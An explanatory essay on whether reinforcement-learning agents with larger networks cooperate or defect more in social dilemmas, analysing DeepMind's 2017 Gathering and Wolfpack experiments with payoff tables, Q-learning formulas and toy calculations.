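# Do more capable reinforcement-learning agents cooperate more or defect more? Capacity, the cost of each option, and what small experiments show

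## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what "more capable" means

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, or fears exploitation if it does not, yet all do better if all cooperate. Examples include fishing fleets that share one stock of fish and neighbours who could drain a common meadow. Cooperating means acting in a way that serves the group if everyone does it, and defecting means acting for oneself at the others' expense. Social scientists and biologists have long studied these choices with small mathematical games. Computer scientists have since used similar games to study artificial agents, which are programs that start with no strategy and learn by trial and error from the rewards they collect. Do such agents cooperate more or defect more as they become more capable?

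More capable agents could plausibly cooperate more or defect more. Mutual cooperation gives both players higher rewards than mutual defection, so a more capable agent might learn to cooperate where a less capable one keeps defecting. But it might also discover sooner how to exploit a cooperative partner. Recent work on language models gives some support to each guess. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four dilemmas. When the models played a dilemma only once, all of them, large and small, defected throughout. The researchers then changed the rules, for example by letting players sign contracts or hand their decision to a mediator, and cooperation became common under the more effective rules. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, which often favoured cooperating in the altered games.

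In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind found that the same increase in the size of agents' neural networks made the agents more aggressive in one simple game and more cooperative in another. Whether more capable agents cooperate more or defect more therefore depends at least on the game. It may also depend on which ability grows and on what makes each option hard to carry out.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

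The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), police hold two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to imprison each for a year. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, both serve two. Testifying therefore shortens a suspect's own sentence by a year, whatever the other does. But if both testify for this reason, each serves two years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent.

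Game theorists reduce the story to four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. For Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a game is a social dilemma when these payoffs meet four conditions:

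- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both: a player has some reason to defect.

The last condition contains the two motives. Greed is present when T is above R, so that exploiting a cooperator pays more than joining it. Fear is present when P is above S, so that defecting protects a player whose partner defects. Both words refer to differences between payoffs and carry no claim about emotions, a point that *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit. Leibo and colleagues use these numbers for the three standard games:

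| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear both favor defection, because defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The stag hunt has fear without greed. In Rousseau's story, retold in *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), hunters can catch a deer only together, but each may leave his post for a hare he can catch alone. Chicken has greed without fear, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for everyone and a player who is sure the other will defect does better to cooperate.

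### How an agent learns what to do

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves its behaviour from numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward.

Total reward needs a definition, because some rewards come soon and others late. The usual one multiplies each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

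r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one when the discount factor, γ, is 0.99, and for almost nothing when γ is 0.9. An agent with a low discount factor will therefore ignore plans whose benefits arrive late, even if those benefits are large.

The 2017 agents used Q-learning, a method built on estimates of how good each action is. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on. Suppose it takes that action, receives reward r and lands in a new situation s′. It then corrects its old estimate:

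Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the new state. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of this error is added to the old estimate. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next Q-value is 3, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, then the error is 1 + 2.97 − 2 = 1.97 and the estimate rises to 2.197. Over many repetitions, a distant reward changes the estimates for the actions that led to it, working back one step at a time.

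An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never learn whether another action was better. The common remedy is to act at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and take the highest-valued action otherwise. Leibo and colleagues started their agents with fully random behaviour and lowered ε to 0.1 during training. In a social dilemma, this exploration is limited because an agent receives the reward for mutual cooperation only when its partner happens to be cooperating too.

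A table can hold all the Q-values for a game with a handful of situations, but a game that the agent sees as images has far too many situations for a table. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, a web of simple units whose adjustable connections turn an input into an output. Their network took screen images from an Atari game and produced one Q-value for each possible action. They trained it on random samples of stored past experience, adjusting the connections to reduce the surprise, and it outperformed all earlier methods on six of the seven games they tried. Each agent in the 2017 study used this design, called a deep Q-network. The network's size limits how complicated a pattern of Q-values it can represent, and therefore how complicated a policy the agent can follow.

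### Two learners in one world

Adding a second agent makes learning harder because that agent is learning too. The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent learns for its own reward and treats the other as part of its surroundings. An action that once worked may then fail because the other agent has adapted. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, independent learners may never settle on stable policies, though in practice they often do well enough. Leibo and colleagues knowingly used this method because they wanted to describe what happens when self-interested learners meet. They called the assumption a kind of bounded rationality, since neither agent reasons about how the other learns.

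A small calculation shows where independent learning leads when the choice is a single move. Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates and y the probability that its partner does. Following the general formula in Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's expected payoff is

xyR + x(1 − y)S + (1 − x)yT + (1 − x)(1 − y)P

Suppose the agent learns by nudging x in whichever direction raises this payoff, taking y as given. The effect of a small increase in x is

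−[ y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S) ]

which is minus a weighted average of greed and fear. In the prisoner's dilemma above it equals −1 whatever the partner does, so x falls steadily to zero. In the stag hunt it equals 2y − 1, and the agent drifts towards cooperation if its partner cooperates more than half the time. In chicken the sign flips, and the agent drifts towards cooperation only if its partner cooperates less than half the time.

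Predicting a partner's move therefore helps in a single round of the stag hunt or chicken, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply whatever the partner does. A better learner of this type just starts defecting sooner. This agrees with the older research that Tewolde and colleagues cite, in which independent learners in one-shot dilemmas tended to converge on defection.

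A bigger network also doesn't let an agent do anything more in a one-move game, because the agent has only two options, it can carry out either one perfectly, and the smallest network can represent both.

### When cooperating takes many steps

Most real dilemmas involve more than a single choice. A fishing crew that means to hold back still has to decide where to go, how long to stay and what to do about the boat next to it. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating and defecting are long courses of action that agents must learn. The labels apply to whole policies, and an individual step need not count as either.

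Leibo and colleagues made this precise for games that unfold over time and in which each player sees only part of the world. They pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks another. Policies that score below one threshold count as cooperative, and policies that score above a second, higher threshold count as defecting. Those in between get no label, because cooperativeness comes in degrees. The researchers then pair cooperative and defecting policies in all four combinations, let them play, and average the long-run rewards to estimate R, P, S and T. If these estimates satisfy the four conditions from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

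The procedure puts a long game and a one-move game on the same scale, but it leaves out how hard each policy was to learn. The four averages measure only what the policies earn after training. Two games can therefore have the same prisoner's dilemma matrix even if cooperation is easier to learn in one and defection is easier to learn in the other.

### What "more capable" can mean

Researchers use "more capable" to mean at least seven different things. Leibo and colleagues varied three of them, one at a time. They varied network size, which stands in for capacity, meaning how complicated a policy an agent can represent. They varied foresight through the discount factor, although a high discount factor is closer to patience than to skill, because it makes later rewards count for more without making the agent better at obtaining them. They also varied experience, by letting agents learn from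 a store of either 100,000 or a million past steps.

Memory of a partner's conduct is a separate kind of capability. Leibo and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from the agent's present view to an action, so their agents could not respond to a partner's earlier behaviour once it was out of view. Language models playing repeated games can do so if the history is in their input. The experiments in *The Memory Curse* (2026) vary the length of this history from 0 to 80 rounds. Reasoning is another kind of capability. Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an experimenter can often switch this on or off. Tewolde and colleagues point to earlier studies in which stronger reasoning went with less cooperation. Their own one-shot games could not have shown such an effect, because the models defected both with and without reasoning, leaving no room for cooperation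 to fall.

Unlike independent learners, some agents also model the other agents. Murphy describes agents that train an extra network to predict what another player will do and feed the prediction into their own policy. Opponent shaping goes further by accounting for how an agent's own actions change what the other agent learns.

Finally, "more capable" can mean generally stronger, as when people rank language models by their scores on tests of coding or mathematics. This sense hardly applies to the agents of 2017. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a deep Q-network trained on one Atari game could not play another well, even though the design and training procedure were the same for every game. General strength does apply to language models, but it is a poor guide to how they treat each other. Among the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular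 leaderboards in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues could identify only two that dealt with situations involving several agents. A newer model also usually differs from an older one in size, training data and reasoning, so comparing the two cannot show which difference changed its behaviour. Enlarging the network while holding everything else fixed avoids this problem, but it tests a much narrower ability.

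### Three costs of an option

"Cost" needs the same care. An option can be expensive in three ways, and extra capability does something different to each.

Implementation difficulty is how hard it is to learn and carry out an option, apart from what it pays. Hitting a moving rival is harder than walking to a piece of fruit. Opportunity cost is the reward an agent forgoes in the game while it carries out the option: time spent chasing the rival is time not spent gathering. A complexity charge is an explicit deduction from the agent's payoff for computation, memory or the size of its strategy. With such a charge, the agent maximises

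(discounted reward from the game) − (charge for complexity)

The first term already includes opportunity cost, because an agent that wastes time collects less reward. The second term is the complexity penalty. Neither term includes implementation difficulty, which affects whether an agent with a given network and length of training ever learns the highest-scoring policy. A bigger network can remove that difficulty. It lowers opportunity cost only if it makes the agent faster at the task, and when complexity is penalized, the agent may score higher by leaving the extra capacity unused.

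The three can also be completely separate. In the environment of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), language-model agents can send each other useful information. An agent's own payoff is the same whether it sends or withholds the information, so greed is no reason to refuse. Helping also takes no strategic sophistication.

Penalizing agents for computation is realistic enough. Murphy observes that any practical agent has limited time and computing power and must weigh the value of a computation against the resources it uses. He calls training agents to do this an open problem. In their 2017 experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied network size but rewarded agents only for what they collected or caught, with no penalty for using a larger network. Any effect of network size in the two games therefore did not come from a penalty on computation.

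## Gathering and Wolfpack: the same increase in network size, opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues built the games Gathering and Wolfpack as grid worlds, small simulated worlds of squares in which agents move step by step. The agents saw, moved and learned in the same way in both games. The games differed in how agents earned rewards and how one agent could leave the other worse off. Agents with larger networks shot at each other more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack.

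### The shared set-up

Two agents learn at the same time in each game. Each sees only part of the map, through a window that extends 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to each side and turns with the agent. The window covers 16 × 21 squares with three colour values each, or 1,008 numbers. An agent sees itself in blue and an opponent in red.

At each step the agent picks one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right; turn left or right; fire a beam; or stand still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

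Each agent has its own deep Q-network, which takes in the 1,008 numbers and produces eight Q-values, one for each action. The network has two hidden layers between the input and the output, each with 32 units by default. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every input reaches every unit in the first layer, the network has about 33,600 adjustable numbers by default and would have about 69,300 with 64 units in each layer.

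The share of steps an agent takes at random (its exploration rate) falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. The default discount factor is 0.99. By default, an agent stores only 100 episodes of past experience, and new steps replace old ones, so it learns mostly from its partner's recent behavior.

### Gathering: apples and a beam

In Gathering, agents collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears in the same place after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is "tagged" and removed from the game for a set number of steps. Tagging gives neither agent a reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

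Some later work uses the name Gathering for a different game. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples regrow faster when there are other apples nearby, so agents that harvest too eagerly damage the supply for everyone. In the 2017 game, apples regrow after the same delay however many remain, so an agent can't ruin the supply by eating too much. It can hurt its rival only by reaching an apple first or by using the beam. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent use of the beam as defecting and leaving the other player alone as cooperating.

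The researchers varied two delays: how long an apple takes to return, which sets how scarce apples are, and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, the equivalent of 40,000 episodes, the agents used the beam most where apples were scarce and tagged players stayed out for a long time. The differences between conditions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where further training changed how often agents used the beam, they almost always used it more.

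A calculation with invented numbers shows why agents would have less reason to attack when apples are plentiful. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every five steps, or 0.2 per step. If apples return at 0.4 per step or faster, both agents can collect at their maximum rate, and neither gains from removing the other. If apples return at 0.3 per step and the agents split them evenly, each gets 0.15, while an agent on its own would get 0.2, a third more. At 0.2 per step or slower, an agent gets twice as many apples while its rival is away. Leibo and colleagues say much the same about their richest worlds, where apples returned faster than a single agent could collect them and the agents did not learn to attack.

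A longer removal, which the paper calls a higher "conflict-cost", harms the victim but benefits the shooter. Suppose apples return at 0.1 per step, so that each agent normally gets 0.05 per step and gains another 0.05 while its rival is out. Suppose also that an attack takes 30 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker gives up about 1.3 apples over those 30 steps. Discounted to the start of the attack, the extra apples it gains are worth about 0.8 if the rival is removed for 25 steps and about 2.3 if the rival is removed for 100, so only the longer removal justifies the attack.

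### What the beam count measures

Leibo and colleagues needed a number for aggressiveness, and they chose

beam-use rate = (beam actions) ÷ (steps on which both players are in the game)

Dividing the number of shots by shared time makes sense because an agent that tags its rival immediately may spend most of the episode with nobody to shoot. If it fires 20 times in the 200 steps it shares with its rival and never in the other 800, it fires on 10 per cent of the steps when it has someone to hit, but only 2 per cent of the steps in the whole episode.

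The measure still has some problems. One comes from exploration. With exploration at 0.1, an agent takes a random action on a tenth of its steps, and one random action in eight is the beam. An agent that never chooses to fire therefore fires on 0.1 ÷ 8 = 1.25 per cent of steps, or 12 or 13 times in a full episode. If b is the share of its other steps on which it picks the beam deliberately, the observed rate is

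0.9b + 0.0125

Exploration therefore shrinks the gap between two agents' beam rates by a tenth and adds the same amount to both rates. It can't make the more peaceful agent look like the more aggressive one, at least while both are present throughout. It does distort ratios. An agent that picks the beam on 1 per cent of its deliberate steps shows a rate of 2.15 per cent, less than double the 1.25 per cent shown by an agent that never picks it.

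Leibo and colleagues do not say whether they measured beam use while the agents were still exploring. They report that when training changed the rate, it almost always raised it, which suggests that they left out the early random phase. An agent acting entirely at random fires on one step in eight. If they had counted those shots, beam use in peaceful worlds should have fallen steeply as exploration declined.

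Dividing by shared time causes a different problem. An agent that removes its rival more often shortens the time both players share, which can raise the figure even if the agent shoots no more than before. The effect depends on whether the count includes shots fired while the rival is out, which is also unclear from the paper. For example, suppose two agents both fire on 5 per cent of all steps and stay in the game throughout, but only Agent A aims well.

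| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with the rival present | 400 | 900 |
| Steps with the rival out | 600 | 100 |
| Shots in the episode | 50 | 50 |
| Rate if all shots count | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Rate if only shots with the rival present count | 5% | 5% |

If all shots count, Agent A looks more than twice as aggressive as Agent B, although both fire the same number of shots. The distortion is much smaller if the agents' only shots when alone are the random 1.25 per cent. Agent A's rate is then about 6.9 per cent and Agent B's about 5.1 per cent.

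Counting only the shots fired with the rival present removes this distortion, but the rate still depends on skill because it counts attempts whether or not they succeed. An agent that needs 10 shared steps and two shots to remove its rival scores 20 per cent. One that needs 40 steps and four shots scores 10 per cent, though it may be just as intent on attacking. A third that fires 20 shots over the same 40 steps scores 50 per cent, though it is the least accurate of the three.

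Some shots may not be attempts to tag the other player. Firing uses up only a step, which is worth little to an agent with no apple in reach. Such steps are more common when apples are scarce, so harmless firing could explain part of the rise in beam use under scarcity. Other shots may be meant to keep the other player away from the apples. In the picture Leibo and colleagues use to introduce the game, the blue player is firing at the spot where the apples reappear while the red player approaches from the south. A count of tags in each episode would help to separate these cases.

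The essay *What counts as defection?* suggests replacing the beam count with a formal test. A researcher would choose a desired combination of strategies in which nobody fires, then use the estimated payoffs to classify departures from it. In the essay's theory, defection is impossible if the chosen combination is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A shot that gains the shooter nothing would presumably not count as defection either. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the combination, and a game with long courses of action has many peaceful ones.

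Researchers who work with language models can also label agents as cooperators or defectors in advance. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of test environments that still uses the 2017 framework, does this by giving the language model GPT-6-Luna one of two role descriptions. The cooperator is told to care about the whole group and to give up some of its own apples for it. The defector is told only to be self-interested. This avoids counting shots, but the label describes the agent's instructions and may not match its behavior. In OpenCleanup, one of the environments, apples grow only if someone cleans, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns more than a defector does when everyone defects. A self-interested agent can therefore have good reason to clean when nobody else will, and the defector's role does not forbid it.

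### Wolfpack: hunting alone or together

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. Either wolf can capture the prey by touching it, and every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, then gets a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets the lone reward. If both wolves are within the radius, each gets the team reward. Leibo and colleagues justify the bonus for capturing together with a story in which a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can guard it better.

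Defecting here means hunting as a lone wolf. It does no direct harm to the other wolf, which simply misses out on the reward. The measure is two minus the average number of wolves per capture. Because a capture involves either one wolf or two, this equals the share of captures made alone. If a share q of captures are solitary, the average number of wolves is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

and subtracting it from two leaves q. An average of 1.7 wolves per capture, for example, means that 30 per cent of captures were solitary.

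Raising either the capture radius or the group bonus, which is the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward, led to more wolves per capture. The wolves also learned two ways of cooperating. In one, they found each other first and then hunted the prey together. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

The bonus could give a wolf a reason to wait, and a larger bonus justifies a longer wait. A wolf beside the prey can take the lone reward now or the team reward later. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting up to 68 steps is worthwhile if the team reward is twice the lone reward, and up to 18 steps if it is only a fifth larger. The real limits would be shorter because these figures leave out the risk that the prey escapes and the delay to any later hunts.

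The effect of the capture radius is harder to interpret because the radius also determines which wolves count as present at a capture. On open ground, a radius of r squares covers a diamond of 2r² + 2r + 1 squares around the prey, which is 13 squares for a radius of two and 41 for a radius of four. A partner moving at random would therefore be roughly three times as likely to count as present at the larger radius. A wider radius also makes real cooperation easier, since the second wolf doesn't have to come as close. The rise in wolves per capture combines both effects. The group bonus is easier to interpret because it changes the reward for a joint capture without changing what counts as one.

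Even at a fixed radius, two wolves can both be near the prey without coordinating, because they are chasing the same animal and will sometimes reach it at about the same time. Leibo and colleagues do not report what share of captures would be joint if the wolves ignored each other, which would be the natural comparison.

A reviewer raised a similar doubt about *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, a later simulation in which groups of up to three predators also learned independently, under either individual or shared rewards. The reviewer noted that sharing rewards made a difference only with two predators, since three did equally well without it, and struggled to see how the word "cooperation" could apply where the predators shared no reward. This objection applies less to Wolfpack, which rewards both wolves for a joint capture, and where the wolves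 responded to the size of that reward. Their response is better evidence of learned cooperation than the number of wolves near the prey.

Exploration affects this measure too. A wolf waiting one step from the prey has a 1.25 per cent chance at each step of capturing it by accident. If neither animal moves in the meantime, the wolf will do so within 20 steps about 22 per cent of the time. Some of the solitary captures could therefore come from wolves that had learned to wait.

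### Larger and smaller networks

After varying the environments, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with two network sizes, which differed in the number of hidden units. They plotted beam use against apple scarcity in Gathering, and the share of solitary captures against the group bonus in Wolfpack.

In Gathering, the agents with the larger network were more aggressive, and Leibo and colleagues write in their account for general readers that this held at every level of scarcity they tried. Scarcity increased beam use, the measure of aggression, for both network sizes. In Wolfpack, agents made fewer solitary captures as the group bonus grew, and those with the larger network made fewer than those with the smaller one.

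Leibo and colleagues call this possibly the most interesting effect they found from changing the agents. Their other two changes, to the discount factor and the store of experience, each moved defection in the same direction in both games, whereas changing network size moved it in opposite directions.

The evidence is stronger on the direction of these effects than on their size. The paper presents the comparison as curves and discusses only which one is higher. It does not state how many training runs each curve is based on. Two runs of the same learning program can end in different behaviour because the initial weights and the random exploration differ, especially when two agents are adapting to each other. A consistent gap across many levels of scarcity is some reassurance, since a fluke at one level would be unlikely to recur at all the others. The paper compares only two network sizes,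 so its results don't show whether the effect would continue, level off or reverse in even larger networks.

Exploration is a poor explanation for the gap in beam use in Gathering, because it adds the same random shots for both network sizes. Dividing the beam count by shared time is a more serious problem, because a larger network that aimed better and removed its rivals more often could have a higher measured rate without firing more often than the smaller one. That would exaggerate the difference in shooting, but the larger network would still be removing its rivals more often, which is the harm the measure is meant to capture. The direction of the result would be misleading only if the extra shots were harmless, fired at nothing while the agent waited for apples. Nothing in the paper suggests this, but beam use alone can't rule it out.

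In Wolfpack, it is unclear what the larger network learned. It may have allowed the wolves to take account of each other, by meeting before the hunt or waiting beside the prey. It may also have made each wolf a better hunter. Two wolves that both track the prey well are more likely to be close to it when one of them captures it, so the share of solitary captures would fall even if neither wolf took account of the other. Better hunting could also raise that share, if the first wolf to arrive captures the prey before its partner gets there. Recording how often a wolf within reach of the prey waits for its partner would distinguish learned waiting from good tracking.

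The comparison also appears to be between agents of equal size, both small or both large. It therefore shows what happens when every agent in a game becomes more capable, not how a large network would treat a small one. A capable agent could behave quite differently with a weak one, because in Gathering an opponent with poor aim is less of a threat, and in Wolfpack a wolf that can't find its partner isn't worth waiting for. The curves don't show what the agents earned, so they can't establish whether the larger networks' extra aggression in Gathering left both players with fewer apples.

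Leibo and colleagues explain the reversal by which option is harder to learn: hitting a moving rival in Gathering, and hunting together in Wolfpack.

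## Why capacity pushed the two games apart

In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player. Defecting by tagging the rival is harder, because the agent has to find a moving player, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only has to follow the prey, while a wolf that hunts with a partner must also keep track of the partner and time the capture accordingly. Leibo and colleagues argue that larger networks increase defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack because they let agents learn the harder behaviour in each game.

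They call the easier behaviour the "default" policy, and they expect the default to be cooperation in some real dilemmas and defection in others. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor, cooperating takes coordination if one has to stand aside for the other, while defecting takes coordination if one wants to block the other's way.

The contrast between easy and hard options is a matter of degree. Peaceful play in Gathering also takes some coordination, because two peaceful agents do best if they avoid heading for the same apple. Capacity alone also gives an agent no motive to attack. An agent that can tag well will keep tagging its rival only if doing so increases its reward, so the explanation depends on rewards as well as difficulty.

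### What the payoff matrices leave out

To estimate R, P, S and T for Gathering, Leibo and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took their cooperators from agents trained in worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from agents trained in worlds with scarce apples and long removals.
2. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each side and played the possible pairings for an episode each.
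3. They entered the rewards in a two-by-two table of payoffs.
4. They repeated this with newly drawn agents until the averages settled, and did the same for every combination of apple supply and removal time.

For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from worlds with a large capture radius and group bonus, and the defectors from worlds where both were small.

Most of the Gathering versions that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself. Fear was present because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no apples, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of chicken. Some settings produced no dilemma.

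Network size has opposite effects in the two games, but this cannot be predicted from their prisoner's dilemma matrices. Leibo and colleagues conclude that adjusting the four payoffs cannot account for one option being harder to learn than the other.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the payoffs in these tables depend on how well the defectors shoot, and these defectors had already learned to aim. If agents that usually miss replaced them, T would fall, perhaps below R, which would remove the greed. Separate tables for small and large networks might therefore show part of the difference between them, but they wouldn't show why the small networks had failed to learn to aim.

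The choice of cooperators may also have exaggerated the fear. Agents from rich worlds with short removals were rarely attacked, so they had little chance to learn to dodge attacks. They probably earned less against practised attackers than a peaceful agent with some experience of being attacked would have.

### A toy example

Some invented numbers show how one increase in skill can have opposite effects. Suppose apples in Gathering return at 0.2 per step, few enough for a single agent to collect them all. Two peaceful agents then get 0.1 apples per step each. An attacker spends 10 steps aiming and collects nothing during that time, which costs it 1 apple. If it succeeds, its rival is out for 25 steps and the attacker collects an extra 0.1 per step, or 2.5 apples. If p is the probability of success, attacking pays when

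2.5p > 1, or p > 0.4

The threshold is the aiming time divided by the removal time, 10/25, because an agent gives up as much reward in each step of aiming as it gains in each step of its rival's absence.

Suppose a lone capture in Wolfpack takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1, or 0.05 per step. Suppose also that a joint hunt takes 30 steps and gives each wolf 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is q, each wolf averages 3q/30 = 0.1q per step from a joint hunt, which is more than 0.05 when q is above 0.5.

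Now let a single number, skill, stand for both probabilities.

| | Skill 0.3 | Skill 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from an attack in Gathering | −0.25 apples | +0.5 apples |
| Reward per step from hunting alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reward per step from hunting together | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Best choice in Gathering | Leave the rival alone | Tag |
| Best choice in Wolfpack | Hunt alone | Hunt together |

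The rules and rewards are the same for both agents, but the more skilled one attacks its rival in Gathering and joins its partner in Wolfpack, while the less skilled one does neither.

An agent with a skill of 0.45 would defect in both games, since it aims well enough to tag but coordinates too poorly to hunt with a partner. A small increase in capability could therefore make agents less cooperative in Gathering before further increases make them more cooperative in Wolfpack. This order depends on the invented numbers, and some other numbers would reverse it.

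The example also favours teamwork by treating 0.6 as the success rate of the pair. If the hunt needs both wolves and each does its part correctly with probability 0.6, the pair succeeds only 36 per cent of the time, and hunting alone is better. Each wolf would need a skill of about 0.71 before teamwork became the better choice. An attacker in Gathering needs no help from its victim, although a victim that learns to dodge will lower the attacker's success rate.

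The supply of apples also matters. Suppose again that an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step. If apples return at 0.25 per step, removing the rival gains the attacker only 0.075 extra apples per step, and it must succeed two-thirds of the time to break even. At 0.3 per step, attacking is a net loss even for an agent that never misses. At 0.4 or more, removing the rival gains nothing, as calculated earlier.

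By this reasoning, the difference between small and large networks should vanish in the richest worlds. Yet Leibo and colleagues write that the larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity they tested. If some of those worlds were too rich for tagging to be worthwhile, the difficulty of aiming can't explain the difference there, and harmless shots become a more likely cause.

### Patience and experience

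Unlike network size, the discount factor and the store of experience affected defection in the same way in both games.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |

In Gathering, an attacker gives up apples now to get more later, so an agent that heavily discounts the future won't attack. Leibo and colleagues explain the discount factor's effect the same way. In the toy example, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the success rate an attacker needs from 0.4 to about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking isn't worthwhile even with perfect aim.

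Their explanation doesn't cover Wolfpack, where the result is harder to understand. A joint hunt takes longer but earns more reward, so more patient wolves should prefer it. If the toy wolves hunt repeatedly, they prefer joint hunts at a discount factor of 0.99 as long as those hunts succeed more than about 53% of the time. At 0.9, they would do slightly better alone even if joint hunts never failed. Leibo and colleagues found the opposite, with more patient wolves hunting alone more often. One possible reason is that a higher discount factor makes learning harder. At 0.99, a Q-value adds up rewards over roughly the next hundred steps, compared with about ten at 0.9, so it depends more on a partner whose behaviour is changing. The paper has no measurement that would confirm this guess.

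A larger store of experience reduced defection in both games. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that experience of the other agent helps with dodging more than with aiming, so attacks become less worthwhile. For Wolfpack, they suggest that a larger store gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

But a larger store holds older experience as well as more of it. A store of a million steps holds a thousand episodes, so the agent learns partly from things its partner did long ago and may no longer do. The agent therefore adjusts more slowly to changes in its partner's behavior, and this steadiness might itself make cooperation easier to learn.

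The suggestion about dodging also exposes a gap in the explanation of network size. Dodging depends on the rival's position and movements just as aiming does, so a larger network should improve both. Larger networks would therefore lead to more attacks only if they helped the attacker more than the victim, and larger stores would lead to fewer only if they helped the victim more. Both could be true, but Leibo and colleagues measured neither aiming nor dodging, and the same reasoning could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Counting hits per shot at each network size and each store size would show whether either suggestion is right.

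Given these results, a general claim that "more capable" agents are more cooperative, or less cooperative, means little. Within Gathering alone, a larger network and a larger store of experience both count as improvements, but they moved aggression in opposite directions.

### Evidence from other experiments

A few months later, the same company published the closest thing to a test of this explanation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) put twelve agents in a game where apples regrow faster near other apples and agents can use a beam to remove rivals for 25 steps. Its three maps had the same number and arrangement of apples but different walls. Each region had a single entrance on one map and three on another, while the last map had no inner walls. An agent can guard a single entrance much more easily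 than an open field.

Rewards were more unequal on the maps where agents could keep others out more easily. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on the ordinary single-entrance map, but they never did on another map, where one region was richer than the rest.

This supports the general idea that agents adopt a hostile strategy more readily when it is easier to carry out. It isn't a direct test, because walls also make guarding more profitable by giving a guard with only one entrance to watch more time to harvest. Perolat and colleagues also measured inequality on these maps, which is only indirectly related to how often agents attack. In another experiment, they mixed agents that had only 5 hidden units with agents that had two layers of 32 units. They chart what each group earned but don't discuss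 the result or report how often each group attacked, so the comparison doesn't show which group was more aggressive.

During training in their game, agents first learned not to fire the beam and to harvest efficiently. They harvested so well that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. They began to tag each other only after that, first where apples were very scarce and later where they were more plentiful. Tagging may have come late because it is hard to learn, but the agents also had little reason to tag anyone until apples ran short, and the order of events fits both explanations.

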